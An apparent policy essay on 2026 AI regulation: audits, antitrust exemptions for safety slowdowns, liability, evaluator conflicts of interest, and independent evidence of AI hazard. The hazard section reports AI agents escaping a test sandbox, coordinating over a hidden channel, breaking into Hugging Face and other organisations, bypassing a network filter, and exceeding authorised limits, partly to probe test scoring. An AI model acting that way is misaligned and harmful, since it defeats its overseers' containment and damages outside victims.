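A power to block particular models would protect incumbents less than requiring every frontier company to have a licence. The leading companies would usually reach a dangerous level of ability first, so a regulator would be most likely to block their models. Incumbents could still benefit if they controlled the regulator. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Tech Policy Press. That authority is a private body funded by the American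 brokers it oversees. If the largest AI companies held most of the seats on a similar body, they could write tests that suited their own models. Congress could reduce this risk by giving outsiders a majority, reserving seats for smaller developers and letting companies appeal to a court.

### Outside audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own safety plan, which isn't the same as checking whether its models are safe. The company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

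That last rule may not cover every conflict. Sacks complained about ties between the evaluator METR and Anthropic's investors. Even without a direct financial interest in an AI company, an evaluator might have a reason to please donors who own shares in it, or to be hard on the company's competitors. Requiring auditors to disclose their large donors would help. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments to the bill clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

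Financial audits give some idea of what complying with AI rules could cost. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required outside auditors to check companies' financial controls, but exempted companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that threshold and found that the requirement roughly doubled audit fees. Other researchers found that some companies stayed small to avoid the requirement. An AI company is unlikely to turn away customers to stay under $500 million in revenue, but it could easily stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ FLOP.

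Audits would protect incumbents less than licences would, since a company can keep selling while the auditor works. A shortage of auditors could change this, because few people know how to examine a frontier model, and the largest developers can book them years ahead and pay more. Illinois requires a company to hire an auditor each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The state could give a newcomer more time if no qualified auditor is free, or assign auditors itself, which would also stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

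### Agreements to slow down

A licence protects incumbents from newcomers, while an antitrust exemption would protect them from one another. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), S. 5105, would grant such an exemption. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the bill, which was introduced on 23 July 2026.

Senators Banks and Schiff presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American models. Its supporters included Google, several AI safety groups and conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Besides sharing information about theft, companies could agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce certain security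 risks, including weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but they wouldn't need its approval.

The bill has some safeguards. A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. Any company with a large commercial stake in a slowdown would find that hard to prove. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the security risks overall.

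Other parts of the bill are more generous to the companies than its sponsors suggested. Banks's office claimed that the bill "explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts". In the U.S. Senate text, that prohibition applies only to the section on sharing information, not the section on delays and limits. An agreement to fix prices would almost certainly fail the purpose test anyway. A boycott is more worrying, because companies could agree to limit the "use" of their models by refusing to supply a certain kind of customer, including start-ups that compete with them, and call this security.

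The government would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a start-up harmed by an agreement might never learn that it existed. The exemption has no end date, and the bill gives the attorney general no separate ground for stopping an agreement that reduces the security risks but badly damages competition. Three changes would fix most of these problems without preventing a sincere pause: extending the ban on boycotts to cover slowdowns, publishing a summary of each notice, and making every agreement expire unless the government renews it.

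Companies may not need an antitrust exemption just to discuss safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to discuss their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Just Security argues for the bill on the grounds that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation and that competition leaves companies less time to build in safeguards.

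Companies could instead request a business review, in which the Justice Department tells them whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department normally publishes its answers, so competitors could read them. But a review gives weaker protection than a statute because it doesn't stop private lawsuits. If the government ordered every frontier developer to slow down, the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

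### Liability in place of audits

Sacks and other critics of AI regulation would rather have courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that laws written for one technology entrench established firms, while ordinary liability law applies to everyone and adapts as cases arise. On this view, liability burdens large companies more than audits do, because a company's expected damages grow with the number of people who use its product.

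Suppose AI companies are liable for an average of ten cents of harm per user each year. A company with 500 million users would expect to pay $50 million a year, while a start-up with 100,000 users would expect to pay $10,000. A $1 million audit would be a minor expense for the large company but a hundred times the start-up's expected annual damages. A law that replaced the audit with liability would help the start-up.

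But the start-up's average cost of $10,000 might come from a one in a thousand chance of a $10 million judgment, which would bankrupt it. The large company faces so many claims that its costs are fairly steady, and it already employs lawyers to handle them. Insurance could spread the start-up's risk, but with no history of AI disasters to base prices on, an insurer may charge a lot. It may also insist on inspecting the company first, which would bring back much of the cost of an audit.

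Liability lawsuits can drive producers out of a market even when their product is mostly safe. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine over injuries they believed it had caused. By the end of 1984 two of the three commercial makers had stopped selling it, and in 1986 Congress set up a public fund to compensate injured children. Most of the suspected brain injuries later turned out to have other causes. The companies were large, so this case doesn't show that liability is worse for small ones.

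A small company may also worry too little about liability. A start-up with $5 million that risks causing a $1 billion disaster would pay at most 0.5% of the damage, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. A rich competitor would have to pay more. Requiring the start-up to carry enough insurance would restore its reason to be careful, but it might not be able to afford the premiums.

Legislators can combine liability with audits. The California and New York laws leave companies' other legal duties in place, so people harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law. Ball would instead let developers volunteer for oversight by competing private bodies and, in return, protect them from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. He was a fellow at Fathom, which promoted a similar bill in California. Competition among these bodies might keep certification cheap, but any start-up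 that couldn't afford it would still face lawsuits from which its largest competitors were protected.

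## Whether the evidence of hazard stands without the companies' word

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. A week later OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had broken in, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This break-in would count as evidence of hazard even if we ignored every warning from frontier developers, because the victim noticed it first.

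### What victims and outsiders found in 2026

Hugging Face found the intruder, but we know it was a group of AI agents mainly because OpenAI said so. We can still use that admission as evidence, since it could cost OpenAI money in court. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how the agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the hidden message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators presumably relied on OpenAI's records of what its agents wrote, but a company has little reason to forge records that incriminate it.

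Google didn't act as if a hack by its AI were good advertising, which is how someone who distrusts the companies might see an AI's ability to hack Hugging Face. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. The details weren't flattering either, since Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used passwords it had found in a public repository in the other two.

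KTVU lists similar admissions from two other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said that a configuration mistake had let its Muse model reach the internet, and then another company's systems, during a test by the security start-up Irregular.

Transluce, a research lab that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times uses "hacked" but elsewhere describes agents that "interacted with U.S. government websites in unexpected ways", which sounds much less serious. Transluce also found attempts to hack a Canadian government website, but said it couldn't confidently blame OpenAI, even though the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. This caution suggests that Transluce wasn't only trying to cause alarm.

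These incidents are good evidence that several leading developers failed to contain their agents, but much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. In most of them the developer was testing a model's ability to hack, so the model was doing roughly what it was told to do, but against the wrong target. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. That supports a narrower worry, that an agent may do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal.

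A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, so any findings it publishes would be better evidence than reports that depend on what a company chose to share.

### Tests by governments and academics

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before and after release. In December 2025 it reported that models' average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. It also tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, and success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, the institute tested these skills in simplified settings, and a model that can perform separate steps may still fail at the whole task.

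The institute has interests too. The British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and wants AI companies to invest in the country, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing their products harshly. Some of the institute's senior staff came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and people who leave such jobs to work on safety were probably already worried about AI's risks.

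METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its best-known result, reported by Business Standard, is that this length doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's figures from January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May the best models could do tasks longer than 16 hours, and METR said its tests could no longer measure them reliably. The tests mostly involve software, and they measure ability, not any tendency to cause harm.

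Academic research also provides evidence about how models behave. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance. Others have since produced the effect in small open-weight models, so nobody has to trust the original team or OpenAI. The result suggests that developers don't fully understand what their training teaches a model, but disturbing answers don't show that the model could act on them.

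Estimates of catastrophic risk itself have to rely on opinion. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Many respondents had no stake in a frontier developer. But only about 15% of those invited took part, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

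Even David Sacks has described a way in which people could lose control of AI. In a clip that Freedom Bunker reproduces, he says his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species that is free to reject human instructions, which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein". Although he campaigns against AI regulation, the remark is not clearly a statement against interest, because he aimed it at Anthropic, which he has criticised for years. It is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks the danger is.

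Even without the companies' warnings, there is strong evidence that AI systems can hack, that their abilities are growing quickly and that developers sometimes fail to contain them. That is enough to justify incident reports and outside tests. The case for stronger measures, such as a legal limit on capabilities, depends more on forecasts. The best-informed forecasts come from people inside the companies, and excluding those forecasts doesn't show that they are wrong.

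### Who pays METR

METR appears often in this evidence, so its independence matters. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022. Sacks has accused it of close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Because the UK institute helps fund METR, the two are not completely independent of each other.

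The ban on employees' donations replaced a looser policy. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The ties between staff are easier to establish, because METR has disclosed them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have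 to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules. Sacks is therefore right about the social ties, though METR has a stronger answer to his claims about money.

### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

The most popular version of the charge about money came from a September post by the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026). He said METR depended financially on Anthropic's success because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, a foundation that funds AI safety groups. Bass concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." Nearly 5 million people had seen the post when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking its claims.

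Some of these ties are real, including a few that Bass's argument didn't need.

| Claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and funds METR | True. Anthropic's announcement in May 2021 names him as the lead investor in the $124 million round. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his money. |
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | True. The same announcement names him. He says that his foundation now holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. |
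| Those shares are worth over $7 billion | Possible, but this is an upper limit. |
| Good Ventures funds METR | METR's list of donors doesn't name it. Money could still reach METR through pooled funds. |
| Other Anthropic investors fund METR | Partly true. Eric Schmidt joined the first round, and Schmidt Sciences gives to METR. The trading firm Jane Street invested in 2025, and METR thanks individuals from the firm. |
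| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies it, apart from the free use of models. |

The $7 billion figure comes from multiplying two numbers. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, and investors valued the whole company at $965 billion in May 2026:

0.8% × $965 billion = $7.7 billion.

Bass treats this maximum as the actual value and says the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. According to Protos, the foundation's latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, because it groups private investments into general categories. Forbes reported only that the shares had gone to an unnamed non-profit. The head of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Moskovitz helped found, said the organization hadn't received the shares.

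Pooled funds make the money harder to trace. METR names Longview Philanthropy's fund, for example, but not the fund's donors. METR also employs Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy. So Bass is wrong about the payroll, but METR's supporters can't reasonably claim that METR has no connection to Anthropic's investors.

Bass accuses METR of two conflicting biases. If it needs Anthropic's shares to rise, it should avoid embarrassing the company, but if it belongs to what he calls an "AI Doom Machine", it should exaggerate the danger. Leniency is the greater concern when judging whether METR can audit Anthropic, and exaggeration is the greater concern when judging whether AI is dangerous. If leniency were the main problem, a harsh METR report on Anthropic would be credible because it would go against the interests of METR's donors. METR's report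 on Hugging Face doesn't test whether it is lenient toward Anthropic, because that report concerned OpenAI, a competitor.

Shared belief may also be a greater source of bias than financial interest. Most of METR's donors presumably gave because they already thought AI could be dangerous, and its staff joined for similar reasons. Such people can work honestly and still look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. The best protection against this bias is to publish methods that a sceptic can repeat.

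### Whether a company can choose its own inspector

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It traces how people move between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money). One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum, which recommends how companies should work with evaluators.

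Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity linked to them had set up the inspectors. He then applies the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many would, but a connection between two organisations doesn't show that either changed a result. Bak-Coleman also made his map of connections with a lot of help from AI, and he asks readers to report mistakes. His comparison leaves out that METR mostly publishes warnings, whereas Kehoe's laboratory reported that leaded petrol was safe.

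Gyges objects, more practically, that METR has too few people to inspect Anthropic properly and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR agrees that it is short of people. According to Business Standard, Barnes told Business Insider that she was struggling to hire researchers even after METR had raised a lot of money.

Anthropic partly addressed this problem in October, when it gave six METR researchers much the same access as its own employees. They received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports and can ask only for narrow cuts, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of how a model is built. METR can tell the public about these cuts and dispute them. But Anthropic still chose its inspector, and no law prevents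 it from ending the arrangement.

The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to its corporate clients. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes closer to that standard than Accenture does.

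Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. That would give Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known AI attack, a working relationship with OpenAI's main competitor. It wouldn't change what Hugging Face detected in July, but it would be a reason to look more carefully at what the company says about OpenAI afterwards.

### The money behind the opposing case

The attacks on METR intensified sharply after 8 September, when the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that drew more than 173 million views. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, criticising METR and claiming that liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

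Many of the most active accounts had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, or political groups such as Leading the Future. Leading the Future's main backers have large stakes in AI, so they have paid for part of the campaign against regulating their own investments.

Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, and he searched for accounts that were already spreading the criticism. His sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties, and he found prolific critics with no known ties. A connection to Andreessen Horowitz also doesn't prove that the firm paid for a post. Bass's map of METR's donors has the same weakness, so anyone who rejects one of these arguments for that reason has the same reason to reject the other.

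In November 2025 the New York Times reported, based on his government filings, that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the report's suggestion of a conflict of interest. Many of those companies would probably gain from lighter regulation, but his claim that METR has ties to Anthropic is still partly true.

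### Who gives regulators their evidence

A common theory of capture is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. Most US federal agencies have to publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can check whether this happens. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and kept the 2,664 that were long enough to contain an argument and weren't copies from a mass campaign.

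They used an AI model to find the sources each comment cited. On a test set, the model missed 10% to 19% of the citations, depending on their form. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited nine or ten. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited more laws and government documents than businesses did, so a company can leave the detailed legal argument to its association.

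Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as industry commenters had in a study of public health rules. They found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, made 55% of all the citations to their own organisations' work. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. This contradicts their table, where 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. The one way businesses did differ was that 64% of the research they cited from their own organisations had not yet gone through peer review.

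The study is evidence against one theory of how companies capture regulators, but only for written comments. It covers many kinds of AI rule, and most of the businesses in it probably don't train frontier models. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where they don't have to cite anything. Counting citations doesn't measure their quality either, and ten weak studies cited by a civil society group are less useful to a regulator than one good study cited by a company.

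### What the pauses cost

Frontier developers have also tried to show that they are sincere by slowing down. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

Both pauses followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers needs to find out why, if only because another break-in could bring lawsuits. The pauses probably slowed OpenAI down and cost it money, but they are little evidence of whether its leaders expect a catastrophe. They were also useful for publicity. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokeswoman pointed to the pause, the Los Angeles Times reported.

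OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. The company's internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Publicity is an unlikely motive, because the news came out through the Wall Street Journal. But customers don't want an agent like that, so a company with no interest in humanity's future might also have held it back. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the cost. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available, so the company lost only the extra revenue a better model would have earned.

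Anthropic's delay looks most like a real sacrifice, because Amodei says no accident prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another.

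Anthropic hasn't published the cost either, but we can get a rough idea. If the new model will eventually add $20 billion a year to revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, then having it six weeks late costs about

$20 billion × 6/52 = $2.3 billion.

The staff cost much less. Even at $1 million a year each, 100 employees cost about $12 million for six weeks. The lost time may matter more than either sum. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the delay.

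Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic had announced new versions of Claude on 9 November, so it had products to sell. It can use idle processors to serve customers. Part of the work, including a search that found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, protects its own secrets, and any company with valuable secrets would want to do that anyway. At the valuation investors paid in May, the 7% rise in Anthropic's shares on the morning of the headlines would have added about $68 billion to its value, far more than the delay is likely to cost. Buying by index funds may explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

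The stock-market listing makes the motive harder to judge. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later, so the announcement could neither have helped it raise that money nor lowered the price it got for the shares. But employees and early investors usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell, so many of them still had a reason to care how the market would react.

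Anthropic has also kept the freedom to change its commitments. In February 2026 it removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It cited the risk of being overtaken, which is similar to Amodei's case for a law. The reasoning is sound, but the company dropped the pledge before it became hard to keep. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the measures he announced in November as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before a new model can help develop its successor, although he wants the law to require at least 60 days.

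Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi, who thinks AI is more dangerous than Amodei does, agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice, which seems fair. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, support from a firm that also wanted to look responsible raised the estimated chance of a hazard only from 20% to 33%, and Anthropic's delay is evidence of about that strength. It would be stronger if Anthropic extended the delay after January while its competitors kept going, or if METR's researchers confirmed that training had really been due to start in November.

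### Employees who gave up shares

A few individuals have given up more, relative to what they had. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, about ten weeks before the company's stock-market listing.

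Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Kokotajlo has said that he advised Coxon before the resignation, so Coxon did have help from an advocate. But Coxon called for a pause in development, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable, so if Anthropic arranged the resignation, it helped to publicize an attack on its own policy.

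Coxon's loss makes it likely that he meant what he said, and he had worked inside a frontier company, but outsiders still can't check most of what he knew. According to Johnston, in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of slowing down, and they gave up very little by doing so. Most presumably kept their jobs and shares. People who think the danger is manageable would do that, and so would people who are as frightened as Coxon but can't afford to leave.
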